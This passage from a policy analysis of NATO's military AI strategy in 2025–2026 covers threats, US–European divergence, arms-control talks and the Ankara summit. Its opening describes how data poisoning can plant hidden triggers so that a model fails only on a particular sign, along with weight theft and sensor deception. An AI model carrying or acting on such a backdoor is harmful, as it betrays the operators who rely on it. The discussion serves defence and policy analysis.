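- **Data.** Poisoned training data can contain hidden triggers, so that the model fails only when it meets a particular sign. It is also possible to leave the model alone and deceive its sensors, for example by blinding a drone's camera or sending false signals.
- **Algorithms.** Spies or hackers can steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and study them for weaknesses. An enemy can also flood a system with inputs that fit no pattern it knows. Models trained on past wars or simulations may be especially easy to confuse in this way.
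- **Computing power.** An attacker can disrupt the supply of specialised chips, hide a back door in them, or cut a data centre's electricity or cooling.

The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind sensors on surveillance platforms, spread misinformation to confuse algorithms, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They ranked computing power as the least vulnerable part of an AI system, after people, data and algorithms.

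The report's main finding is that the weaknesses of military AI resemble existing cyber risks and are not fundamentally new, but their consequences grow once commanders depend on AI to understand what is happening. This is persuasive for stolen passwords, power cuts and damaged cables, which good security and backup systems can address. It is less reassuring for poisoned data, which can be hard to detect even though the type of attack is familiar. A poisoned model may work normally until it meets its trigger, and the report warns that operators may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction.

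That uncertainty could be dangerous in a crisis. If Maven suddenly stopped showing Russian movements near a border, commanders would have to work out whether Russia had attacked the system, a sensor had failed or the troops had left. The report argues that these conditions make miscalculation more likely, even though AI alone does not make a conflict more intense. Workshop participants considered how to respond to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to start with diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and thought the target, the damage and any deaths would matter more than whether the drones used AI.

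Kunertova built the scenarios from two questions: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened.

| | Rivals feel no more threatened | Rivals feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | Guarded opportunism | Brave new world |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | AI fatigue | Minority report |

The report considers "guarded opportunism" the most plausible scenario. In it, cable cuts, intrusions into data centres and information operations become routine but stay below the level of war, and NATO responds slowly because it relies on national governments for some cyber operations. In "brave new world", which is less likely but more dangerous, autonomous systems fight faster than people can intervene, and states treat a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics, as a weapon against AI.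 In "minority report", exaggerated claims about AI drive the competition. The "AI fatigue" scenario serves mainly as a comparison.

Besides its advice on training, suppliers and military objectives, the report recommends that NATO:

- keep backup systems and practise using them, and spread data centres across more places
- agree in advance which attacks would trigger a response, and delegate some command authority for cases where time is short
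- plan for jamming and other electromagnetic attacks from the start
- keep enemies uncertain about how its most sensitive AI systems work.

The advice on backups is the easiest to act on, because an exercise can show whether a headquarters still functions after its AI tools fail. Delegating authority would be much harder because NATO decides by consensus. Allies would have to agree before a crisis on what a commander may do without asking them, and some may see this as giving up political control. Secrecy about AI systems could also conflict with NATO's principle of explainability and traceability. According to the report, secrecy should not weaken accountability inside NATO. Preserving that accountability would require giving reviewers access to details withheld from the public and enemies.

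The revised strategy covers part of this threat. It aims to "protect and monitor our AI technologies" and stop adversaries exploiting Allied technology, and it calls for trusted, good-quality data. Its summary does not discuss how forces should carry on if they lose their AI systems. At a NATO conference on 18 November 2026, however, Ellermann-Kingombe spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). NATO also acknowledged there that its operations increasingly depend on civilian digital systems outside military control.

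### Disinformation

Generative AI makes it easy to produce false statements, images and recordings, adapt them to different audiences, and imitate real officials or journalists. This material may be most useful to attackers during an emergency, when people urgently want information and cannot easily check it. For example, hackers might cause a blackout and then circulate a forged recording of a minister saying that the government had cut the power to supply the army. People would be more likely to believe the recording during a real blackout, and a technical failure could become a political dispute.

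In a three-day exercise, the NATO-Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz (JATEC) rehearsed a combination of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-generated disinformation. FDD, a Washington think tank, described the exercise in *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) and concluded that NATO's readiness gap was one of coordination, awareness and speed. The Cyber Coalition 2026 exercise also included a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation.

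Exercises like these can show how quickly officials share information and agree on a reply. They are much less useful for estimating how many people a real campaign would convince, because the participants know that the news is invented. The number of fakes is also a poor guide, since many people may never see or believe them. A better test would compare people who had seen a false claim with similar people who had not, and question both groups again some weeks later. NATO needs such evidence to decide which claims to answer, because a public reply can bring a false claim to more people's attention.

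Disinformation can mislead software as well as people. A program that summarises news and social media for a commander might treat hundreds of AI-written posts as independent reports of the same event. Analysts could reduce the risk by requiring the program to show its sources and checking whether several reports come from the same one.

The Atlantic Council report describes hypothetical campaigns that present NATO's AI as unethical "killer robots" and accuse the alliance of breaking its own principles. NATO has not published its toolkit for responsible AI. If it did, people could see how it checks its systems, and officials could answer such a campaign more convincingly than with a denial.

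The revised strategy describes disinformation more fully than any other threat, but its public summary does not explain who should respond to a false claim or how quickly. This could cause delays when a claim affects several countries, because each government may want to check the facts and approve the wording before NATO speaks for all of them.

### Dependence on American models

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and banned foreign nationals from using them, which forced a worldwide shutdown. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to The Next Web. That month Anthropic also expanded its access programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The White House separately limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American firms. Such controls may keep a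 powerful tool away from attackers, but they can also deprive Allied defenders of it. The revised strategy is meant to help Allies "safeguard access to vital components", but its summary does not cover what should happen if one Ally cuts off another's access to a model. NATO cannot order Washington to keep a model available, but it could prepare for another interruption by connecting models from several countries to its cyber defence systems, as it has done with Maven.

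## 2025 to 2026: the United States and Europe diverge on responsible use

When the Allies agreed on NATO's six principles for responsible AI in 2021, they could assume that the United States already followed most of them, because the Pentagon had a similar list. In 2026 the US government issued two texts on military AI that put speed first. Neither text mentions NATO's principles or withdraws the United States from them, but parts of the new policy are hard to reconcile with them.

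### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US secretary of war ordered his department, in a six-page strategy, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The secretary expected a long race in military AI, and his main argument was that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

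Under the strategy, the department wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. One of seven leading projects gives such models to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

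The secretary also listed "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including some in testing, certification and security approval. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. This does not abolish testing, and some of the delay probably comes from duplicated paperwork. For example, the strategy calls for one part of the department to accept another's security approval of the same software. But the board could also waive a safety test that only department policy requires.

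A separate passage redefines "Responsible AI" under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The strategy does not list responsible AI among the blockers, although Defense One (2026) counted it as one. It narrows the term to the political slant of a model's answers and the supplier's terms of use, whereas responsible use in NATO's principles covers how people test, understand and control a system.

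Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past and must now adopt it quickly across its workforce, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

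The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has more safeguards than the Pentagon's strategy. In it, Trump requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, gives officials 120 days to write standard test methods, and plans a test range for national security uses. It also forbids using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech.

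To justify moving faster, the memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dangerous dependence on single suppliers. It adds that competitors kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Analysts usually take these competitors to mean China above all, though neither the memorandum nor the published strategy names the country.

The table compares NATO's principles with the two American texts.

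| NATO principle | American texts of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI must operate within the law, and suppliers must permit "any lawful use" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders remain accountable, with the emphasis on Americans' rights and privacy |
| Explainability and traceability | No general requirement |
| Reliability | Required, with testing, but officials can waive tests that no statute requires |
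| Governability | People must be able to monitor a system and correct it |
| Bias mitigation | A ban on "ideological" bias, with no mention of gender or ethnicity |

The two sides are furthest apart on explainability and bias. A developer who changes a model because it makes more mistakes about one ethnic group is following NATO's sixth principle, bias mitigation. The Pentagon's ban on ideological tuning does not necessarily prevent this, since making fewer mistakes also makes a model more truthful. But a cautious supplier might avoid such changes in case an official mistook them for ideological tuning.

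The biggest open question for Allies is how much human control Washington will require over its own forces' autonomous weapons. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its 2023 directive, which requires human judgement in the control of such weapons. The Pentagon had not issued a new version by late September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Washington Post.

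### The dispute with Anthropic

Memorandum 11 requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows, though exceptions can last up to a year.

By then the Pentagon was in a dispute over such control with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to RTVI, the Washington Post reported that US forces had used Claude to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

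The courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

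The case shows that the Allies cannot rely on an American company's terms of use to keep a shared system within limits they care about. An Ally that wants such limits will have to negotiate them with Washington or write them into its own contracts. The majority's reasoning also applies in Europe. If a supplier's influence over its models endangers the supplier's home country, a foreign government that buys the same models has at least as much reason to worry.

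### The European case

The International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn (ICDS, 2026) makes the fullest argument that the alliance has split. Its brief of 24 November, *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Washington once led the push for global norms on military AI. Europeans assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would follow the common principles. The brief argues that competition with China led Washington, in the second Trump administration, to "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy".

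According to the brief, the United States increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. European governments also want to adopt AI, but they do not treat speed as an end in itself, and they ask how to make the technology safe, transparent and accountable.

The brief finds that European countries have adopted military AI unevenly and need to speed up. It says they should be able to use it in war without American help, which would require advanced models of their own and an entire European AI industry. This advice is hard to follow because a government short of time will be tempted to buy the finished American product. Several European governments are looking for alternatives to Palantir, with limited success so far.

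Memorandum 11 keeps reliability, human control and accountability in some form, so "cast aside" is too strong for some of the six principles. The phrase fits the Pentagon's strategy better, which accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. The assumption about American weapons was also optimistic from the start, because without a public certification standard, European buyers had no common way to check whether a system met the principles.

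Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the European problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in game theory where each side gains by refusing restraint whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had accepted it. He told Reuters that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

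### The American reply

The best American answer is that the two 2026 texts protect responsible use in the way that matters most in a war. Memorandum 11 places responsibility on commanders who answer to an elected government. If a company could bar its model from helping with a lawful mission during a campaign, it would be setting military policy without having been elected. Europeans have reason to sympathise, since they also worry about a "kill switch" in American software.

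Delay also kills people. A soldier with an outdated system may miss an incoming drone, and a slower intelligence analyst may direct a strike at a building that civilians have since entered. The memorandum argues that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. Declarations and review boards in Brussels do not restrain Russia or China. NATO's own revised strategy called it vital to use AI "as soon as possible", where applicable, so the Pentagon could say it is doing what the Allies agreed to do.

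This reply is persuasive about company vetoes and shows that delay carries risks, but it is weaker on testing. Whether AI makes strikes more precise depends on how often the system is wrong, which people learn by testing it under realistic conditions. Thirty days may be enough to check a new model that summarises contracts, but it is probably too short for one that helps choose targets, unless the testers already have good data and methods. The reply also leaves Allies at risk of losing access, because the memorandum prevents companies from switching off American systems but does not promise Allies that Washington will not switch off theirs. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models made that a practical concern.

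### The A Coruña declaration

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are one indication of where each Ally stands. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. The United States supported the outcome documents of both. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a non-binding declaration with 20 principles.

The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. They call for risk assessment and robust testing and training. They also call on governments to share information on how they oversee military AI, where national security permits. Much of this resembles NATO's own principles, and some resembles Memorandum 11.

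Only 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit signed its outcome document. It was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China supported. Three weeks later, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document and more than 50 for the 2023 one.

The list of states in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Türkiye. The eight members not listed are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.

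The list does not include reasons. Poland and the three Baltic states all border Russia or its Kaliningrad region, and may not want to limit themselves while Russia does not. But Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine, which is at war with it. Another possible reason is that governments that rely on American troops might not want to sign a text the United States had refused. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than before, even without a legal obligation.

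The endorsements are weak evidence of what armies do, because a country may test its systems well or badly whether or not it signs. But they show that a quarter of the Allies, including the largest, did not join a voluntary text close to what all of them had accepted in NATO.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties, like NATO's members, decide by consensus, and they last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

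An expert group finished three years of work there in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules. The Washington Post, as summarised by RTVI, reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text in about 15 hours on the last day. One would have required a person to check AI-chosen targets before a strike. Others would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, and governments to take ethical considerations into account. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, and the State Department did not respond to its questions.

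Three months earlier, Trump had ordered American agencies to make their AI reliable. The United States therefore seems to accept reliability as its own policy while resisting it as an international rule. That fits Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September, in which he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The United States might therefore follow much of NATO's 2021 text in practice but still refuse to sign a stronger one.

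On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained and five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, the only Ally among the five.

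European governments were less united on what those negotiations should produce. Belgium was the only Ally among seven countries that proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. Norway called for a strong mandate to agree on prohibitions and regulations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye, which all develop AI-enabled weapons, opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Both statements can be true if some governments preferred a voluntary text but would have accepted a protocol as a compromise.

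The decision came at the treaty's review conference in November. A clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was then weakened. By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. This became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would accept neither, and both were gone by 3:30. In the final text, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it will be binding.

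Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. The diplomats The Guardian interviewed said the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. But Washington had also proposed a five-year process, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), and had shown no wish for binding rules. Russia did most of the blocking in November, but the United States would probably have resisted a treaty even without Russia's opposition.

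The divide between the United States and Europe in the talks depended on the issue. Britain, France and Germany were closer to the United States than to Belgium on a binding treaty, but all four European countries signed voluntary principles in A Coruña that the United States did not sign. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

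### Buying and operating together

Allies buy much of their military software from American companies, which will design products for their largest customer, the Pentagon. If the Pentagon does not ask for records that explain how a model reached its answer, a European ministry that wants them may have to pay extra or go without. European buyers would have more influence if they all requested these records using the same contract clause. NATO's six principles could supply the outline for that clause, but somebody would have to write the details.

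Faster updates also make it harder for allies to test models and still use compatible versions. Suppose an American supplier releases a new model every 30 days and US forces deploy each one, while a European army needs 90 days to test a model for the same task. By the time the European army approves one version, US forces will be using one that is three releases newer. The European army can then use the older version, which may no longer work well with the American one, or skip its own tests and deploy the newest.

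Common test methods would let the Europeans rely on some of the American results. The methods that Memorandum 11 orders could be a starting point, if Washington shares them and the Allies consider them strict enough. The Pentagon's strategy also requires modular systems, with documented connections that let another company replace a part. That could make it easier for Allies to connect their own software or change suppliers.

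In a joint operation, each country follows the rules that bind it. AI makes this harder because one country's software can shape another's decision before anyone notices that their rules differ. For instance, an American system might send a list of 40 possible targets to a multinational headquarters, where a Belgian officer has to approve a strike on one of them. Belgium might require a person to have checked the original images, while American rules might allow reliance on the software's label. The officer would need to know whether a person had checked the images for that target, and the list might not show it.

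NATO could solve part of this problem with the data tags it already uses in Maven. A tag on each suggested target could show which model proposed it, when someone last tested that model and whether a person had looked at the evidence. Each country could then apply its own rules to the same list. Countries would still have to agree on what counts as a human check and trust whoever filled in the tag.

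### The chance of a new text

NATO decides by consensus, so the United States can block a new AI strategy it considers too restrictive, and any other member can block one it considers too weak. A stronger rule on human control of autonomous weapons looks unlikely because the United States would not accept one in Geneva and several large European Allies preferred voluntary language. Allies would more easily agree to adopt AI faster, though some governments might insist on new safeguards in return.

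The same rule prevents any single Ally from removing the six principles from the 2021 text, and the NATO Enterprise remains committed to them even if one member's priorities change. Allies that want further commitments could agree on them among themselves. For example, the 24 that endorsed the A Coruña declaration could adopt a common contract clause or test method and invite others to join. They would not need US approval, but they would have to decide what to do when an American system they all depend on does not meet their standard.

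## July to December 2026: the Ankara summit and the state of the strategy

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, two years after endorsing the revised AI strategy, and did not revise it again. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) has one sentence on AI: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." It gives no budget or date for the cloud, and does not name the models or mention the six principles.

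The leaders also endorsed the Innovation Scale-Up Package, a plan to help newer companies produce military technology in large quantities. NATO's (2026) list of key announcements has no separate entry for AI and focuses more on defence spending, factories, fuel pipelines and counter-drone systems.

### What a warfighting cloud would do

A cloud is a group of shared computers that people use over a network instead of keeping all their data and programs on their own machines. A warfighting cloud would combine data from many countries' radars, drones and satellites and send the results to commanders and weapons.

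The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *NATO's digital arsenal* explains the advantage by comparison with Link 16, the secure data link that NATO forces use today. A radar receives echoes, called plots. Its own computer identifies which plots are real objects and turns them into tracks, and Link 16 carries only the tracks. This suited the limited computers available when engineers developed the link. But each radar discards the echoes it cannot identify, even though faint echoes from several radars might together reveal a drone.

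For example, suppose a small drone has a 1 percent chance of being in a certain patch of sky, and a radar is ten times as likely to receive a faint echo from there if the drone is present. One such echo raises the chance of a drone to about 9 percent, so the radar's computer would probably discard it. Echoes on two radars raise the chance to about 50 percent, and echoes on three raise it to about 91 percent. (Each echo multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, 100:99 and 1,000:99.) The calculation assumes that the radars make their mistakes independently, but a flock of birds could cause false echoes on all three.

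Ukraine's command system, Delta, already combines raw data from sensors of different makes, according to ECFR. Allied forces have tried something similar on a small scale. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank* reported that, in a four-day experiment in Romania, they merged data from three radars by different manufacturers into one national air picture without modifying the equipment. The data went into a network for NATO's eastern flank in which each country keeps control of what it provides. The result was technically encouraging, but a test with three radars in one country raises few of the legal and political problems of sharing data among 32 members.

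The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 calls for a "federated" cloud, in which members keep their own systems and connect them under common rules instead of putting all their data in one place. Within this cloud, a separate "warfighting information domain" would combine sensor data and link sensors to weapons. Some computing would take place close to the fighting, which would help units whose connections are poor or under attack.

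A federated design fits the way NATO works. The Atlantic Council's April 2026 paper *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues that NATO has enough sensors but struggles with speed, integration and trust. A cloud could let Allies process intelligence together while each still owned its data. The paper also recommends that NATO make interoperability standards mandatory for all new surveillance and reconnaissance systems by 2029. The leaders called their cloud "interoperable" in Ankara but set no such requirement.

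### Money, dates and models

The closest thing to a budget is a contract that the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) signed with the consulting company Accenture on 7 July, at an industry forum held alongside the summit. The contract is for the Protected Business Network, a cloud for NATO's classified work. It runs from 2026 to 2033, is worth about €200 million and will serve about 29,000 users, according to NCIA's *NATO advances towards more agile and resilient digital infrastructure* (2026). That works out to about €1,000 per user per year.

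At the signing, NATO's Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe spoke of an "interoperable transatlantic cloud architecture", NATO reported. The leaders used almost the same words in their declaration a day later. But the agency's network is probably not the same project as the cloud in the declaration, because the agency does not call it a warfighting cloud and describes it mainly as a place for NATO staff to communicate and use data. The network may become part of the larger cloud.

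Classification level is another reason to keep them apart. Dylan Browne, who heads the agency, said the Protected Business Network is a public cloud for work at NATO Restricted, a level below Secret. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reported his remarks from Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2026. He estimated that about 80 percent of administrative and operational work is at that level, and said NATO had put the public cloud on 15,000 devices. NATO's policy does not allow Secret work in a commercial cloud, and Browne said it was still open whether more sensitive work would move there.

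A system that links radars to weapons would probably need to handle a lot of Secret data. Admiral Pierre Vandier of Allied Command Transformation said in November that keeping secret information in a commercial cloud was "a major problem", according to Adevărul. NATO could instead use clouds on its own premises, as it plans to do at its centre with Ukraine. This would explain why Nathan Anderson, a digital policy adviser at the US mission to NATO, said that NATO was already moving Secret-level work to the cloud.

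Anderson also gave the only public date for the wider project, describing a vision of an alliance-wide cloud by 2030 that gives people access to data "at all levels". AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026) quotes him asking how to connect 33 entities (the 32 Allies and the NATO Enterprise) while balancing national control of data with access to it. The date looks ambitious because NATO's contract for its own network runs until 2033 and does not cover the Allies' networks.

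NATO has made more progress on approving suppliers. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, became the first very large cloud provider approved to handle NATO Restricted data, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*. Spain's national cryptographic centre assessed the service against a NATO security directive, and NATO shared the result with every Ally. Countries still have their own approval processes but can complete them faster. Allies could reuse each other's tests of AI systems in the same way, but NATO would first need an equivalent directive for AI.

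NATO was already using or installing several "powerful AI models" before the summit, in Maven and in the cloud for its centre with Ukraine. Browne said NATO was processing more than 10 billion tokens a day with one provider to find and repair security flaws. That matches the 300 billion a month that OpenAI reported, so the provider is probably OpenAI. Browne wanted to add a second model and compare the results, which would help if the two models miss different flaws.

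NATO runs smaller models on its own computers for intelligence and logistics. Browne also hopes to use AI in purchasing. His agency spends more than $2 billion a year on technology, and a traditional purchase can take 12 to 18 months from the first request for information to the choice of a supplier. Early work suggested that AI could cut some of these steps to weeks. These efforts did not depend on the declaration, which describes adoption already under way.

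### The Innovation Scale-Up Package

NATO's June 2025 adoption plan dealt mainly with how quickly armed forces buy and test new products. The new package adds help for companies that have a working product but cannot make enough of it. NATO set out the package's three parts in a public text.

In the first part, NATO tells companies what its members need. Its first public "demand signal" covers five areas: making large land formations more effective, defending against air and missile attacks, striking distant targets, treating and evacuating the wounded, and supplying forces. AI is not one of them, although it could help with all five. This approach is sensible because a company that knows the military problem can propose a simpler solution if AI is not the best one. But the list is too general to design a product from. A company hoping to sell supply-planning software would still have to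 find out which army needs it, what data that army has and how much it will pay.

Allies also agreed to link innovation contests and trials to contracts identified in advance. This may help AI companies more than the list does. Without that link, a start-up could win a contest, perform well in an exercise and then wait a year while the ministry organised a separate purchase.

In the second part, NATO calls on banks, pension funds, venture capital firms and other investors to "significantly increase" the share of their money that goes to new defence technology over the next three years, and to invest mainly in companies and funds located in Allied countries. It sets no amount, and investors have no obligation to respond. Governments said they might encourage investors by sharing risks or investing alongside them.

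The third part, the NATO Engine, is a platform that puts companies in touch with factories that have spare capacity. For instance, a start-up that makes 20 AI-guided drones a month and receives an order for 2,000 could use it to find a car-parts factory to build them. NATO would not be a party to the contract, and the companies would have to obtain any export licences themselves. A pilot began in July 2026 with 3D printing, engineering services and contract manufacturing. The platform could help makers of drones and sensors, but it would be of little use to companies that sell only software.

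The package also loosens the wording of the 24-month limit on adoption. Allies now commit to adopting new products "in general within 24 months", and a footnote lets the time vary with the product's type and maturity. NATO's innovation page still gives 24 months as the maximum. The looser wording could allow more time to test an immature AI system, but it could equally excuse ordinary delays.

The package mentions neither the six principles nor any specific tests for AI. Allies aim to "grow the proportion" of new products in their forces but, as in the 2024 AI strategy, give no starting figure.

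Another decision in Ankara may do more to encourage testing. Allies plan to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone systems over five years, under an initiative called NATO's Drone Edge, and to set up a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". Many such systems use AI to recognise drones. NATO has not announced that it will include the reliability and governability principles in the marketplace's tests, but doing so would give companies a commercial reason to meet them.

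### Expectations and verdicts

Shortly before the summit, The Next Web predicted that leaders would officially "barely mention" American control over the most capable cyber models, even though European governments were frustrated about access to them. The prediction proved correct. The declaration commits Allies to adopting powerful models but contains no promise that the United States will keep supplying them.

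The Atlantic Council report of March 2026 made recommendations to NATO on training, technology companies and backup systems, but these do not appear in the declaration or among the key announcements. NATO may still be working on them at a lower level, since summits rarely settle such details.

Most early assessments of the summit were about money and relations with the United States. Axios' *NATO goes aircraft shopping at Turkey summit* (2026) said people might remember the summit mainly for its deals, which included more than $50 billion in new procurements. The most prominent purchases were aircraft, including Triton surveillance drones and GlobalEye early-warning planes, according to NCIA's *Tens of billions in new procurements revealed at the NATO Summit* (2026).

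*NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, concluded that the European Allies had achieved their unspoken aims of avoiding a public argument with President Trump and showing unity. These aims may help explain why the summit text covered AI only briefly, because a longer text would have raised the questions on which Washington and the Europeans disagree. The Istanbul Policy Center (2026) called the summit a major win for NATO but thought the decisions that would shape its future were still to come.

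ECFR's commentary pays the most attention to AI. It calls the declaration "short but consequential" and argues that whoever sets the standards for the cloud will control how Allies operate and upgrade their forces. Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones of different makes. The United States presents the software as open source, meaning anyone may read and change the code. But European manufacturers told ECFR they could not see substantial parts of it, and the US Air Force manages the updates.

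American export rules also cover some of this software. ECFR cites the Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles that Britain and France gave Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia, because the missiles relied on American planning software and data and Washington had to approve such use. A European army that built its drones around American software could face similar restrictions.

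ECFR therefore wants all participating governments to have access to the cloud's source code, and wants a multinational authority to certify and distribute it. It recommends that the EU and close partners build their own system, despite the cost, if the United States refuses. ECFR's concern about control is well founded, and the missile case is good evidence for it. The claim about hidden code is less certain because it rests on interviews with developers at two companies.

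Open code would let governments check for hidden restrictions, but they would still need common tests, because they could not tell from the code around an AI model how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank. Even a separate European system would have to exchange data with American forces, so Europeans would need to agree on some standards with Washington.

### The status of the AI strategy

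At the start of December 2026, NATO's AI policy still consisted of the 2021 strategy and the revised version of July 2024. NATO's innovation page, updated on 30 November, lists both texts and no later one. Its entries for July 2026 include the Scale-Up Package, the counter-drone initiative, a trial catalogue of new products and a roadmap for quantum technology, but no revision of the AI strategy. NATO does not appear to have announced a new review.

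Reports that NATO is about to update the strategy are old. C4ISRNET published its article on 30 November 2023, and its sister site Defense News also carried it. The article describes the update that leaders endorsed in Washington in July 2024, but undated copies were still online in 2026 and could easily be mistaken for current news.

Foreign ministers approved NATO's quantum strategy in November 2023. In July 2026, without rewriting the strategy, NATO approved a roadmap for carrying it out that covers priority uses, testing, standards, protection and training. NATO's page lists no equivalent for AI. An AI roadmap could name the most important uses and the tests each one needs, which would address several criticisms of the 2024 text without changing the principles.

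### How a further revision would come about

NATO has not published a date for the next review of its AI strategy. It justified the last revision, in July 2024, by the "unprecedented development and widespread availability" of technologies such as generative AI. By that standard, the jump in AI models' hacking ability since then is already a good reason for another revision.

The Digital Strategy of January 2026 similarly requires the Digital Policy Committee, which also leads on AI, to update the strategy when there are "significant changes in the strategic context". NATO also plans regular reviews of all its digital rules, including strategies on particular topics. The AI strategy is probably included, but NATO does not name it or say how often the reviews will take place.

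The committee would probably prepare a new text, and all 32 Allies would have to accept it before ministers or leaders endorsed it. The last revision took less than eight months from announcement to endorsement. Another could take longer because, according to ICDS and others, the United States and Europe are now split over how to balance speed and safety.

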